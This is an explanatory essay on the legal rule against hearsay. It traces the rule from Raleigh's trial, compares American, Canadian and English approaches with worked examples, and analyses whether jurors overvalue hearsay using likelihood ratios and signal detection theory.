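# Excluding Hearsay, and Whether Jurors Overvalue It

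## What hearsay is and why courts exclude it

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers in court to prove that the statement is true. Courts in England, the United States, Canada and other common-law countries have traditionally refused to hear most of it, because the person who made the statement is not there for the opposing side to question, or cross-examine. One of the main arguments for excluding hearsay is that jurors would give untested statements too much weight. Psychologists have been studying whether they do since the early 1990s.

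Whether an out-of-court statement is hearsay depends on what a party offers it to prove. Suppose a car fails to stop and hits a cyclist. At the trial, a passenger testifies that a week before the accident she heard a mechanic tell the driver, "Your brakes are going." The mechanic does not testify. He is the declarant, the person who made the out-of-court statement, and the passenger is the reporting witness, the person who repeats it in court. If the cyclist's lawyer offers the mechanic's words to prove that the brakes were bad, they are hearsay, because used this way they help the cyclist only if the mechanic was right.

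Suppose instead that everyone agrees the brakes were bad, and the dispute is over whether the driver had any warning. The passenger's testimony about the mechanic's words is then no longer hearsay, because what matters is that the driver could hear them. Even if the mechanic was guessing, or lying to get business, the driver would still have had a warning. A judge who admits the words for this purpose may add a limiting instruction, which tells jurors to use them as proof of the warning and not as proof about the brakes.

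The line between hearsay and non-hearsay is not always clear. In *Testing Tribe's Triangle*, Sevier (2015) imagines a dispute over a will in which one side produces letters that address the dead man as someone of sound mind. Sevier classes the letters as non-hearsay if they are offered to show that he was competent. An English court reached the opposite conclusion on similar facts in *Wright v. Tatham* (1837).

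### The trial of Sir Walter Raleigh

Lawyers usually explain the hearsay rule with the trial of Sir Walter Raleigh, which predates the rule. Raleigh, a soldier and courtier, was tried for treason on 17 November 1603 in the great hall of Winchester Castle. The Crown alleged that he had plotted with Lord Cobham to obtain 600,000 crowns from abroad, depose James I and put Arabella Stuart on the throne. No perfect transcript exists. *The trial of Sir Walter Ralegh* (Lyons, 2011) prints a text that combines two later versions, which agree on the arguments but differ considerably in detail.

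Nearly all the evidence against Raleigh came from Cobham, who was himself a prisoner. Cobham at first denied the whole affair, until his examiners showed him a letter in which Raleigh had drawn their attention to Cobham's dealings with a foreign ambassador. Enraged, Cobham called Raleigh a traitor and said he would never have entered into the business without Raleigh's instigation. A clerk read this statement out in court. Raleigh, relying on hearsay himself, replied that Cobham had spoken in passion and had repented before he reached the foot of the stairs, "as I heard".

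Raleigh kept asking for Cobham, who was close by, to come and repeat the charge, and said he would confess himself guilty if Cobham maintained it to his face. The judges refused. Chief Justice Popham explained that Cobham, once in the room, might "for favour or fear retract" what he had said, and that the jury might thereby be "inveigled", or misled. Popham's worry about the jurors' judgement was the opposite of the modern one, since he wanted to protect them from the live witness and leave them with the written statement. He also told the court that he had seen Cobham at the time of the confession and that Cobham's face and manner had satisfied him, so even the declarant's demeanour reached the jurors second-hand, through a judge.

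Some of the other evidence was multiple hearsay, a statement that has passed through two or more people before it reaches the court. A priest named Watson had told his examiners that George Brooke, Cobham's brother, had told him that Cobham had said that he and Raleigh were plotting to destroy the king and his children. Raleigh protested that on such proof he might be "massacred by mere hearsay". Overbury's *The Arraignment and Conviction of Sir Walter Raleigh*, printed in London in 1648, gives almost the same phrase. According to Lyons, the judges told the jurors that this evidence served mainly to show that Cobham had named Raleigh before he felt betrayed, and so before he had a motive for revenge. This was an attempt to treat Cobham's words like the mechanic's warning, as relevant because of when he spoke them. But the evidence was still hearsay, because the claim that Cobham had spoken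 to Brooke at all rested on what Brooke and Watson had told their examiners, and the jury heard neither man questioned.

The Crown produced one live witness, a ship's pilot named Dyer. He testified that in a merchant's house in Lisbon a gentleman had told him that the English king would never be crowned, because "Don Cobham and Don Ralegh will cut his throat" first. Accounts of the trial differ on the wording, and in Overbury's version the gentleman says that the two men would "make him away before it were long". A questioner could have tested whether Dyer had really been in Lisbon and what he had heard there. But questioning him could reveal nothing about the plot, because the claim came from an unnamed stranger and nothing in Dyer's story explained how the stranger knew. Raleigh dismissed the remark as the talk of "some wild jesuit or beggarly priest". Sir Edward Coke, prosecuting, replied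 that the stranger must have had it from some earlier intelligence.

Late in the trial, the jurors heard two letters from Cobham. In one, which Coke said was written the day before, Cobham renewed the accusation and added that Raleigh had sought a Spanish pension. In the other, which Raleigh produced from his own papers, Cobham swore before God that he knew of no treason by Raleigh. The letters contradicted each other, and because Cobham was absent, the jurors could not ask him which he stood by. They convicted Raleigh in under fifteen minutes. James postponed the execution, and Raleigh was beheaded in 1618.

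Raleigh's trial shows why an accused man wants his accuser in the room. Sevier reports that legal scholars believe the drafters of the Sixth Amendment to the United States Constitution, which gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, had Raleigh in mind. The trial is much weaker evidence that jurors overvalue hearsay (give it more weight than its reliability justifies). The result of almost any treason trial of the period was, in Lyons's words, "a foregone conclusion". Raleigh also admitted in open court that he had been offered a pension and had kept quiet about it, and his part in the plot is still uncertain. If the jury would have convicted him anyway, we can't infer from the verdict how much weight it gave to Cobham's accusation.

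### How the rule grew

Medieval courts had no hearsay rule because they had little use for one. Jurors were local people who investigated matters themselves outside the courtroom, and much of what they knew must have been second-hand. Sevier (2023), in *Evidence-Based Hearsay*, describes how judges began to control what jurors heard as jurors stopped investigating and became a passive audience for witnesses.

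Historians disagree about when this control became a rule. John Henry Wigmore, the American scholar whose 1904 treatise dominated the subject for most of the twentieth century, dated it to the last quarter of the seventeenth century. The legal historian John Langbein dates it later. In Sevier's account of Langbein's view, courts in the late seventeenth century still seem to have admitted hearsay "aplenty", although lawyers already understood that something was wrong with it. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as having a rule, because judges can disapprove of a kind of evidence for decades before they reliably exclude it. Sevier describes the early enforcement as inconsistent and incomplete at best.

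The dispute over why the rule arose matters more here. Wigmore held that common-law judges developed it because jurors, without cross-examination, would overvalue what absent people had said. He thought trained judges did not share this weakness, so a judge who decided the facts alone did not need the rule. English courts of equity, such as Chancery, also excluded hearsay even though they sat without juries. Wigmore answered that they had simply copied the common law.

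Koch (2018), in *The Hearsay Rule's True Raison d'Etre*, disputes this using case reports and early treatises, mostly from 1550 to 1750. Koch finds seven separate rules that gradually merged into one. Two seem to have appeared first in equity, two in equity and common law at about the same time, and three only at common law. If that is right, copying cannot be the full explanation, because equity judges, who sat without juries, were excluding some hearsay before the common-law courts did. According to Koch, they did so because certain kinds of hearsay were too unreliable to support any decision, and because anyone who decides the facts, trained or not, needs to watch witnesses testify and hear them cross-examined. Koch concedes that the surviving reports are patchy, but the order of events still makes it hard to treat distrust of juries as the rule's only origin.

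Distrust of juries became the standard explanation for the rule, whether or not it was the original one. A much-quoted version comes from the *Berkeley Peerage Case* of 1811, a dispute in the House of Lords over the succession to an earldom. Sir James Mansfield, then Chief Justice of the Common Pleas (the more famous Lord Mansfield had died in 1793), remarked, as quoted by Sevier, that "no man can tell what effect [hearsay] might have upon" jurors' minds. Read literally, his remark means that nobody knew what jurors did with hearsay, not that they gave it too much weight. He preferred not to take the risk. Nobody ran an experiment to find out for about 180 years.

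Sevier also notes that the justification for the rule has changed. Early nineteenth-century lawyers tended to say that hearsay was too weak to support a verdict because the declarant had not sworn an oath or faced questioning. The modern justification adds the concern that jurors are poor judges of such evidence.

### The four dangers and the two triangles

In 1948 the evidence scholar Edmund Morgan analysed the dangers of hearsay in an article that later writers built on. The resulting list contains four ways an untested statement can mislead. The speaker may be lying (insincerity), or the words may not mean what they seem to mean (ambiguity). The speaker may also have seen or heard the thing wrongly (faulty perception) or remembered it wrongly (faulty memory). These four testimonial dangers apply to everything anyone says, in court or out.

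In *Triangulating Hearsay*, Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe (1974) drew the juror's reasoning as a triangle, a diagram that American law students still learn. The declarant's words are at the lower left (A), the declarant's belief is at the top (B), and the fact is at the lower right (C). A juror must reason up one side, from the words to the belief, and then down the other, from the belief to the fact.

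In the mechanic example, the words "Your brakes are going" are A. To get from A to B, the juror must conclude that the mechanic believed the brakes were failing. Two of the dangers lie on this leg. He may have been inventing a fault to sell a repair, or he may only have meant that the brakes would need replacing within the year. To get from B to C, the juror must conclude that his belief was correct, and the other two dangers lie on this leg. He may have misjudged a worn part in poor light, or he may have inspected two cars that morning and confused them by the afternoon. Any one of these problems would make his words an unreliable guide to the brakes.

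There is no hearsay problem when a juror can go straight from A to the conclusion, along the base of the triangle, without asking what the speaker believed. For example, the mechanic's words can be used as a warning, to show that the driver was on notice, because that requires only that the mechanic said them and the driver heard them.

Tribe's own example is harder. In 1971, as the United States government prepared a nuclear test at Amchitka, Alaska, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, James Schlesinger, announced that he would take his wife and daughters to the site. Suppose a party in a later lawsuit offers the trip as proof that the test was reasonably safe. The trip supports that conclusion only through Schlesinger's belief that the test was safe, although it looks like ordinary circumstantial evidence because it is an act rather than a statement. He may not have held that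 belief, since he was trying to calm public fears, and if he did, he may have misread or forgotten some of the data. All four dangers are therefore present. Similarly, the letters to the dead man in the will case suggest that he was competent only if the people who wrote to him thought so and had good grounds, which helps explain why courts could differ over them.

Tribe considers an objection to the whole scheme. A strict behaviourist would say that jurors need not consider what the speaker thought, only how often brakes turn out to be bad when mechanics say they are. Tribe answers first that jurors will consider what the speaker thought, whether or not they should. His second answer is that the frequency depends on such things as how often mechanics lie and how well they see, so information about a particular declarant's honesty or eyesight would still change the estimate. The second answer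 is stronger because it gives even someone who cares only about track records a reason to want the declarant questioned, which is to learn which track record applies.

With hearsay, jurors must work through the triangle twice. They heard the passenger, not the mechanic, and her testimony has its own triangle: her words in court, her belief that the mechanic said the brakes were going, and the fact that he said it. Only after accepting that he said it can the jurors start on the mechanic's triangle, from his words to his belief to the state of the brakes. This raises the number of possible failures from four to eight.

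Cross-examination works well on the four possible weaknesses in the passenger's testimony. Opposing counsel can ask how far away she stood, whether an engine was running, whether she is a friend of the cyclist, and when she first told anybody. But counsel cannot ask the mechanic whether he took the wheel off or only listened to the driver describe a noise. The jury in Raleigh's case had the same problem with Dyer. His own triangle could be tested, but the one that mattered belonged to a man in Lisbon. Watson, Brooke and Cobham formed a chain of three triangles, and none of the three men was cross-examined.

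A lawyer can still challenge the declarant's triangle to some extent when the declarant is not in court. Temple Law School teaches the triangle as four grounds for attacking hearsay, either while questioning the person who repeats it or in closing argument. The cyclist's opponent can get the passenger to agree that she never saw the mechanic near the wheels, and can tell the jury that the mechanic had every reason to exaggerate because he had a repair to sell. But the lawyer cannot put either point to the mechanic and get his answer.

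An ordinary witness also takes an oath and testifies in person. The committee that drafted the United States Federal Rules of Evidence in 1972 listed these with cross-examination as the conditions under which witnesses should testify, hoping that together they would expose inaccuracies. The oath mainly discourages lying, through conscience and the threat of prosecution for perjury, and does nothing to correct an honest mistake. Testifying in person lets jurors observe the witness's demeanour, such as hesitating, reddening or looking away, which also bears mostly on honesty. Only cross-examination addresses all four dangers, which is why most arguments about hearsay concern its absence.

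### The accuracy argument

The case for exclusion on grounds of accuracy has two premises:

- **Unreliability:** untested statements are, as a class, less reliable than tested ones.
- **Juror error:** jurors will not allow for this, and will overvalue the statements.

If both premises hold, keeping hearsay from jurors could make verdicts more accurate. That argument depends on both premises, but some other defences of the rule, such as fairness to the accused, don't require either.

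Unreliability alone does not justify excluding hearsay, because courts routinely admit weak evidence. Sevier lists experts who contradict each other, character witnesses with an obvious bias, and eyewitnesses who may well be wrong. Judges let jurors hear these witnesses and trust them to weigh the testimony. Hearsay is one of the few kinds of evidence excluded by default, and even so the federal rules make nearly thirty exceptions, mostly for statements that lawmakers thought trustworthy. A defender of the rule therefore has to explain why jurors who can weigh a doubtful eyewitness's testimony cannot do the same with hearsay.

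The best reply is that the man in the field faces cross-examination, so the jurors find out about the glasses, but they never find out about any similar problem with the mechanic. This is a serious point, close to what Koch thinks the early judges had in mind. But missing information misleads only jurors who don't notice it is missing. A juror who thinks "I have no idea whether he even looked at the brakes" has already started to discount the statement because nobody tested it. The argument still depends on jurors failing to do this.

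The accuracy argument for exclusion also depends on jurors greatly overvaluing hearsay. Excluding a statement gives it no weight, which is wrong for most hearsay too, since what a mechanic says about brakes is usually worth something. Suppose, on an arbitrary scale, that his statement deserves a weight of 3 and jurors would give it 4. Admitting it leaves them 1 away from the right weight, while excluding it leaves them 3 away. Exclusion is more accurate only if they would give the statement more than 6. This measure is crude, since a verdict depends on all the evidence together and a small error can matter a great deal in a close case. Still, finding only that jurors give hearsay somewhat too much weight would not be enough to justify excluding it, and finding that they give it too little would count against the accuracy argument.

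How much weight jurors actually give hearsay is a factual question that is hard to answer from real trials, because juries seldom explain themselves and nobody can run the same trial again with the mechanic in the witness box. Researchers therefore use mock jurors, who judge a simulated or summarised trial. In a typical experiment, everybody reads or watches the same case except for one detail. Researchers randomly assign some participants to get the key fact from an eyewitness who testifies in person, some to get it from a reporting witness, and sometimes others not to get it at all. They then compare the groups' verdicts and ratings of the evidence. Because the groups were assigned by chance, a difference too large to put down to luck must come from the detail that changed. These experiments are less realistic than trials, since nobody goes to prison, a written summary may take ten minutes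 to read where a trial takes days, and in many studies the participants never deliberate together.

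## How courts decide which hearsay to admit

No common-law country excludes all hearsay. American federal judges mostly ask whether a statement belongs to a listed category. Canadian judges ask whether they need the particular statement and can rely on it. English judges in civil cases admit nearly all hearsay and then decide how much weight to give it. English criminal courts have also relaxed the rule against hearsay, but not as much.

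Suppose a thief snatches a woman's bag in a crowded market, and a bystander shouts, "That's Danny from the garage, he's got her bag!" A stallholder hears the shout but never sees the thief's face. By the time the police arrive, the bystander has gone, and nobody knows his name. The shout is hearsay at Danny's trial because the prosecutor wants the stallholder to repeat it as proof that Danny was the thief.

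### Fixed categories in the United States

Most of the federal hearsay exceptions are in Rules 803 and 804. Lau (2018) counts twenty-eight in those two rules in *Reliability of Dying Declaration Hearsay Evidence*. The exceptions in Rule 803 apply even if the declarant could come to court, while those in Rule 804 apply only if he can't, for example because he is dead or missing.

The shout might fit two of the Rule 803 exceptions. An excited utterance is a statement about a startling event, made while the speaker is still under the stress it caused. A present sense impression is a description of an event, made while it is happening or immediately afterwards. The judge checks whether the shout meets these conditions, not whether the bystander seems believable.

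The prosecutor must still show that the bystander saw what he described, which can be hard with a stranger. The law professor Liesa Richter collected state cases on this for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2016), which proposes changes to the federal rules. In a Florida case, a woman who had slipped in a shop testified that an unknown bystander said the floor "should have been mopped up 15 minutes ago". She won, but the appeal court reversed, partly because nothing showed that the bystander had been in the shop fifteen minutes earlier. In an Ohio case, a man came into a house and said that Terrell was outside, still kicking somebody. The court allowed a witness to repeat this because the witness had gone to the porch and seen two more kicks himself. Danny's case falls between these two, because the words "he's got her bag" suggest that the bystander was watching, but the stallholder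 can't confirm who he was watching.

Courts admit excited utterances on the theory that shock briefly stops people from reflecting, and so from making things up. Afzali (2017), in *Letting Sleeping Dogmas Lie*, traces this theory to Wigmore. Lau (2016), in *Review of Scientific Literature on the Reliability of Present Sense Impressions*, looked for evidence on the committee's behalf. He found no study that directly tested this exception or the one for present sense impressions, so he relied on general research about lying, perception and memory.

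Some of that research supports the theory. Inventing a lie generally takes more mental effort than telling the truth, especially when the lie must fit a coherent story. But deciding to lie is a separate step, and the effect of time pressure on that decision depends on motive. According to Lau, people with no reason to lie tend to tell the truth by default, while people who stand to gain may lie by default and need time and effort to be honest. If so, haste is a much better sign of honesty in a bystander with no stake in the matter than in someone who has just had a fight with the person she accuses.

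Excitement also affects accuracy. Lau cites experiments in which anxious people were worse at recognising faces and at telling sounds apart. A gun tends to draw attention to itself and away from the face of the person holding it. Sevier cites a study of visitors to the London Dungeon, a horror attraction, in which high arousal went with poorer recall, but also a 2016 experiment in which stress did no consistent harm to identification. The evidence is mixed, then, but it bears on what matters most in Danny's case. A stranger in a market has little reason to frame a mechanic. He could easily mistake someone else for him, and excitement offers no protection against that. (It may help that he seems to have known Danny already, since familiar faces are easier to recognise.)

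Courts admit **present sense impressions** because of their timing. Someone who describes an event as it happens has little time to forget it or to plan a lie. The point about memory is hard to dispute, and Lau adds that people perceive things more accurately when they are attending to them. The point about lying is more doubtful. Wigmore, who thought shock was what prevented lying, called timing alone an "arbitrary and unreasoned test". Later experiments suggest that timing does help, but only if the delay is very short. People lied significantly more often with three seconds to prepare than when they had to answer within half a second. Yet Afzali reports that judges have stretched "immediately" to as long as twenty-three minutes.

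Judge Richard Posner criticized the hearsay exceptions for immediate and excited statements in *United States v. Boyce* (2014). A woman had called 911 to report that the father of her children had a gun and was "going crazy for no reason". She did not testify, and the jury heard the recording. Posner agreed that the conviction should stand under the existing rules, but he saw no good evidence that such statements are especially truthful. He cited a study by the psychologist Monica Whitty and colleagues, who found that spontaneous lies were more common than planned ones.

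The evidence scholar Ronald Allen has questioned how useful that study is for judging the exception, as Sevier notes. One good reason for doubt is that the study is about the share of lies that are spontaneous, but a court needs to know the share of spontaneous statements that are lies. Suppose people make 1,000 spontaneous statements, 20 of them lies, and 50 planned statements, 10 of them lies. Two-thirds of the lies are spontaneous, yet only 2% of the spontaneous statements are lies, compared with 20% of the planned ones. With these invented numbers, Whitty's finding would be true and the exception would still be sensible. In *The Hearsay Rule as a Rule of Admission Revisited*, Allen (2016) also wants anyone proposing reform to first consider the objectives of evidence law as a whole and how well the hearsay rule serves them.

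**Dying declarations.** Suppose the thief also stabs the woman, and she names Danny, believing she is about to die. If she does die, Rule 804 lets a witness repeat her words in a homicide trial. The traditional reasons are that people near death lose their ordinary motives to lie and that the court has no other way to hear from her. Sevier points to evidence that dying people often have impairments, such as a shortage of oxygen, that affect memory, perception and speech. Health workers in Brazil also reported that dying patients commonly had visions of dead relatives. I would put more weight on the evidence of impairments here, because visions at the end of a long illness are a poor guide to what a stabbing victim says within minutes. Neither kind of evidence bears on whether people near death lose their motives to lie.

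The rules admit what a patient says for the purpose of diagnosis or treatment, because a patient who wants the right treatment has a reason to be accurate. If the woman survives and tells a doctor that Danny punched her in the jaw, this exception would cover the punch but usually not Danny's name, which the doctor doesn't need in order to treat her. But Sevier cites surveys in which people admit lying to their doctors. In one, by the medical booking company Zocdoc, 22% of millennials said they were more likely to confide in a trusted beauty or fitness professional than in a doctor, compared with 12% of older people. This is weak evidence against the exception, because keeping quiet about something embarrassing is different from inventing an injury, and Lau's review suggests that leaving things out is the easier way to deceive.

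Psychological research partly supports the categories, some more than others. Posner wanted judges to rely much more on Rule 807, a residual exception for hearsay that fits no category but seems trustworthy and is better evidence than anything else the party can reasonably get. The committee unanimously declined to make the changes he proposed in *Boyce*, according to minutes published by U.S. Courts. At a symposium it held in 2015, the practising lawyers all preferred fixed rules. They argued that if judges had broad discretion, nobody could predict what a jury would hear, which would make cases harder to settle and more expensive to prepare.

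Committee members also said that an exception could have a basis other than reliability, such as jurors' ability to weigh a particular type of hearsay properly using common sense. That is a sensible reason to admit the shout, but it is hard to reconcile with the accuracy argument, which holds that jurors cannot be trusted to do this. When the categories are based on reliability, jurors have less to discount, because only supposedly good types of hearsay are admitted.

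A recent change to Rule 801 depends on cross-examination instead. Suppose the bystander told a friend the next day that the thief was Danny, but testifies at trial that it was someone else. Under the old rule, jurors could generally use the earlier statement only to doubt his testimony, unless he had made it under oath in a formal proceeding. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) described that rule as "very limited". Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note* explains that the amendment removes the requirement of an oath in a formal proceeding, so jurors can treat the earlier statement as evidence that the thief was Danny. The lawyers can ask the bystander in court why he changed his story. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted the amendment on 8 April and ordered it to take effect on 1 December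 2026. It should now be in force, since only an act of Congress could have stopped it.

### Case-by-case decisions in Canada

The Supreme Court of Canada began to move away from fixed categories in *R. v. Khan* (1990). A girl aged three and a half told her mother, soon after a visit to a doctor, that he had sexually assaulted her. The trial judge ruled that she was too young to testify and excluded her statement to her mother because it came too late to count as spontaneous under the existing exception. The Supreme Court held that the mother should have been allowed to repeat the statement. It was necessary because the child could not testify, and it was reliable because she had no reason to invent it, she spoke without prompting, she described something a child her age would not normally know about, and there was semen on her clothing.

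Canadian courts adopted necessity and reliability as the general test for admitting hearsay, which they call the principled approach. A statement that fits one of the old hearsay exceptions is still presumed admissible, but the other side can argue that this particular statement is unnecessary or unreliable.

*R. v. Khelawon* (2006) set out two ways to show that hearsay is reliable. The manager of a retirement home was accused of assaulting elderly residents, who had died or become unfit to testify before the trial. One had made a video statement to the police. The prosecution could show either that the circumstances left no real concern about whether the statement was true, or that the jury had an adequate substitute for cross-examination, such as a video of a sworn statement by someone who could now be questioned. The resident's statement failed both tests. He was frail and had grievances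 against the home, and an employee with her own grievance might have influenced him. Nobody could now ask him about any of this.

At this stage, the judge decides only whether the statement is reliable enough to admit. The jury, or the judge in a trial without one, later decides whether to believe it. *R. v. Bradshaw* (2017) concerned how far other evidence can help establish that reliability. In a video re-enactment of two murders, a man named Thielen said that Bradshaw was involved, but he refused to testify at Bradshaw's trial. The Supreme Court held that the jury should not have seen the video. Supporting evidence counts only if it addresses the specific reason the statement might be unreliable. Taken with the circumstances, it must leave truth or accuracy as the only likely explanation for the statement. Much of the evidence supporting Thielen's account showed that he knew about the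 murders but did not rule out that he was lying about who had helped him.

In Danny's case, the judge might admit the shout under the old exception for spontaneous statements. If the judge has to apply the principled approach, necessity is easy to show if the police have made a proper effort to find the bystander. Reliability is harder to show. There is no video, oath or chance to question the bystander, so it depends on whether the judge can rule out a mistake about the thief's identity. Evidence that Danny was in the market that morning would not help much, because the bystander could have mistaken the thief for Danny whether or not Danny was there. It would help more if the police had stopped Danny two streets away, five minutes later, with the woman's purse in his jacket, because a mistaken bystander would then have had to name, by coincidence, a man who was carrying her property.

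This method reflects much more trust in judges than in jurors, who see the statement only after the judge has dealt with most of its possible flaws. Oddly, it also makes hearsay easiest to admit when the prosecution needs it least, because the evidence that gets the shout admitted would be strong evidence against Danny even without it. But distrust of jurors cannot fully explain the test, because Canadian judges also apply it when they sit alone.

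### Admission and weighing in England

English courts used to be strict about admitting what bystanders shouted. In *Teper v. The Queen* (1952), the Privy Council, which heard appeals from British colonies, quashed a shopkeeper's conviction for burning down his own shop. A policeman had testified that he heard an unknown woman shout at a man driving away, accusing him of leaving while his place burned. She was more than two hundred yards from the fire, which had started about twenty-five minutes earlier. The court held that her words were too remote from the event to count as part of it.

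Parliament abandoned this approach for civil cases in the Civil Evidence Act 1995, under which a court cannot exclude evidence on the ground that it is hearsay. A party should give notice that it intends to use hearsay, and the other side can ask to call the declarant for cross-examination if he can be found. Section 4 then tells the court to consider anything that bears on the statement's reliability, and in particular:

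- whether the party could reasonably have produced the declarant as a witness
- whether he made the statement at about the time of the events
- whether it is multiple hearsay
- whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent things
- whether the statement was edited, or made jointly with someone else or for a particular purpose
- whether the party seems to be using hearsay to stop the court from evaluating the evidence properly.

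If the woman sues Danny for the value of her bag, the shout is admissible, and the six factors in section 4 favour giving it weight. Nobody can find the bystander, he spoke at once, and the stallholder heard him directly. There is also no sign that he had a motive to mislead, that his words were edited, or that hearsay is being used to avoid scrutiny. But the six factors don't include the shout's main weakness, which is that the bystander may have identified the wrong man. A judge can take this into account because section 4 requires courts to consider all the circumstances, but a judge who considered only the six factors could give the shout too much weight.

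The Act suits English civil cases, where juries are rare and a professional judge usually weighs the evidence. The judge also has to give reasons, so a losing party can see how the judge weighed the hearsay and may be able to appeal.

Criminal trials for serious offences have juries, and the Criminal Justice Act 2003 is more cautious about hearsay. It admits hearsay if a statute or a surviving common-law exception allows it, if all the parties agree, or if the judge decides that admitting it is in the interests of justice. One part of the Act covers witnesses who are dead, ill, abroad, missing or too frightened to testify, but the court must know who they are, so this part does not cover the unknown bystander. The prosecutor would have to argue either that the bystander was so overpowered by the event that the court can disregard the possibility of invention or distortion, which is a strong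 claim to make about a man watching a bag-snatching, or that admitting his shout is in the interests of justice. To decide whether it is in the interests of justice, the judge must consider, among other things, how reliable the bystander seems to have been, how important the evidence is and how hard it would be for Danny to challenge it.

If the jury hears the shout, Danny's lawyer can attack the absent bystander's credibility, and the judge should warn the jury about the limits of the evidence. The judge must also stop the trial if the hearsay is so unconvincing, given its importance to the case, that a conviction would be unsafe. English law therefore lets jurors weigh more hearsay than Canadian law does, but under the judge's supervision.

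### Convictions that rest mainly on hearsay

The European Convention on Human Rights gives defendants a right to question the witnesses against them. In January 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the United Kingdom had violated this right in two cases, because each conviction rested solely or decisively on a statement by someone the defendant had no chance to question. In one case, two patients accused a doctor, Al-Khawaja, of indecent assault, and one of them died before the trial. In the other, Tahery was convicted over a stabbing, and the only witness who said he saw Tahery do it was too frightened to testify.

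In *R. v. Horncastle*, decided that December, the UK Supreme Court refused to follow this ruling. Lord Phillips argued that the safeguards in the 2003 Act made a strict rule unnecessary, and that such a rule would have perverse results. More convincing hearsay is more likely to be decisive, so courts would have to exclude the best hearsay and could admit the worst. The rule would also be hard to apply, because a judge has to rule on a statement before knowing how the rest of the evidence will turn out, and jurors never explain which evidence decided the case.

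The first objection is good but not conclusive. Hearsay can convince jurors because it is reliable or because they have not noticed its flaws, and a rule aimed at decisive hearsay gives some protection in the second case. The value of that protection depends on how well jurors weigh hearsay, which neither court had measured.

Strasbourg's Grand Chamber reconsidered both cases in December 2011 and largely accepted the British argument. A conviction based solely or decisively on hearsay is no longer automatically unfair, but the court must check whether there was a good reason for the witness's absence and enough safeguards to make up for it. Al-Khawaja lost because the dead woman had told two friends about the assault soon afterwards, and the other patient, whom his lawyers could cross-examine, gave a strikingly similar account. Tahery won because the frightened witness had come forward only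 two days after the stabbing, nothing else in the case offered a good way to test his account, and the judge's warning to the jury was not enough to make up for this.

Danny's position would also depend on whether the jury can check the shout against other evidence, such as the police finding the purse in his jacket. If the shout is the only evidence, his case looks much more like Tahery's, and arguably worse, because Tahery knew who his accuser was.

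There is very little data on whether these more open systems produce better or worse verdicts. Posner predicted that his proposal would make correct outcomes more likely, while Brodin (2016) calls the British reforms "a cautionary tale" in the subtitle of *The British Experience With Hearsay Reform*. Neither view rests on a count of wrongful convictions and acquittals before and after a reform. Such a count would be hard to make, because courts seldom learn for certain who was guilty, and English law generally makes it a crime to ask jurors about their deliberations. The closest evidence on outcomes in Richter's survey is about a much smaller reform. Florida and Ohio let judges exclude a present sense impression that seems untrustworthy, and she found that their appeal courts rarely relied on this power and mostly reached the results that the federal rule would have produced.

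## How much an untested statement ought to count

Nobody can tell whether jurors overvalue the mechanic's remark about the brakes without some idea of what the remark is worth. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which Kaplow (2013) describes as the strength of information in supporting one hypothesis over another. For a report, it is the number of times more probable the report is if the reported fact is true than if it is false:

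*L* = *h* / *f*

Here *h* is the hit rate, the probability that the speaker makes the report when the fact is true, and *f* is the false-positive rate, the probability that he makes it when the fact is false. Suppose the mechanic would say "Your brakes are going" for 80% of cars with bad brakes and 10% of cars with sound ones. These numbers, like those in the worked examples below, are invented. Then *h* is 0.8, *f* is 0.1 and *L* is 8. If *L* were 1, the remark would be worthless, because he would be equally likely to make it whether the brakes were bad or sound.

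A juror uses the ratio by multiplying her starting odds by *L*. This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. If the other evidence gives a 20% chance that the brakes were bad, the odds are 1 to 4. The mechanic's remark, with an *L* of 8, raises them to 8 to 4, or a 67% chance. Two jurors who start with very different opinions of the driver can still agree that *L* is 8.

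Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, used likelihood ratios to study trial evidence, but they deny that any piece of evidence has a "true" weight. Trials concern one-off events, and every juror brings different experience to them. The accuracy of the figure of 8 therefore depends on the 0.8 and the 0.1, and nobody has counted how often this mechanic is right. The ratio is still useful because it shows what follows from a juror's own assumptions. In a laboratory, researchers can also set the rates themselves and check people's answers.

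The ratio also improves the earlier comparison between overvaluing hearsay and excluding it. Likelihood ratios multiply, so the natural way to measure the distance between two of them is by their logarithms. Excluding a statement treats it as if *L* were 1, which has a logarithm of zero. On this scale, exclusion comes closer to the right weight than admission does only if jurors would give the statement more than the square of its correct ratio. They would have to give more than 64 to a statement whose correct ratio is 8, but only more than about 2 to one whose correct ratio is 1.4. So exclusion is much easier to justify for very weak statements than for strong ones.

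### Where the two rates come from

Each rate combines several ways the mechanic could end up saying the brakes are bad. Suppose that out of 100 cars with sound brakes, he wrongly thinks 6 have bad ones and says so, and he lies about another 4 to get the work. That makes *f* 0.1. Out of 100 cars with bad brakes, he misses 15 and doesn't bother to mention another 5, which makes *h* 0.8. The evidence scholar Richard Friedman proposed this kind of breakdown and called it route analysis. It traces each route from the fact, through what the speaker believes, to what he says, and gives each route a probability, which in effect puts numbers on the two legs of Tribe's triangle.

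Questioning the mechanic can change these numbers considerably. If it revealed that his garage doesn't repair brakes, he would have no reason to lie about them, so the false-positive rate would fall to 0.06 and the ratio would rise to about 13. If it revealed that he never took a wheel off and wrongly condemns 20 sound cars in 100 rather than 6, the ratio would drop to about 3.3.

*The Mystery of the Available Declarant* notes that Tillers and Schum (1992), in *Hearsay Logic*, used signal detection theory to analyse the hearsay rule. Psychologists developed the theory to study how people detect faint sights and sounds. The version that Schum and Martin describe separates how well a witness can tell whether something happened from how readily he reports it. Faulty perception affects the first, while motives and expectations affect the second.

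How readily a witness speaks up can greatly affect how much his statement should count. Take three mechanics who are equally good at telling bad brakes from sound ones. The first is the one above, with a ratio of 8. The second wants work and speaks up at the slightest doubt, so he catches 95% of bad brakes but also condemns about 32% of sound ones, for a ratio of only 3. The third hates to alarm people and reports only half of the bad brakes he sees, but he condemns fewer than 2% of sound ones, for a ratio of about 30. (These figures use the theory's standard assumption that impressions vary along bell-shaped curves.) Schum and Martin point out that a statement from a poor observer who is reluctant to speak can count for as much as one from a sharp observer who is eager to. They also distinguish bias from lying, since a witness can be keen to say something he honestly believes. The passenger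 may have heard every word the mechanic said without knowing which of the three he was.

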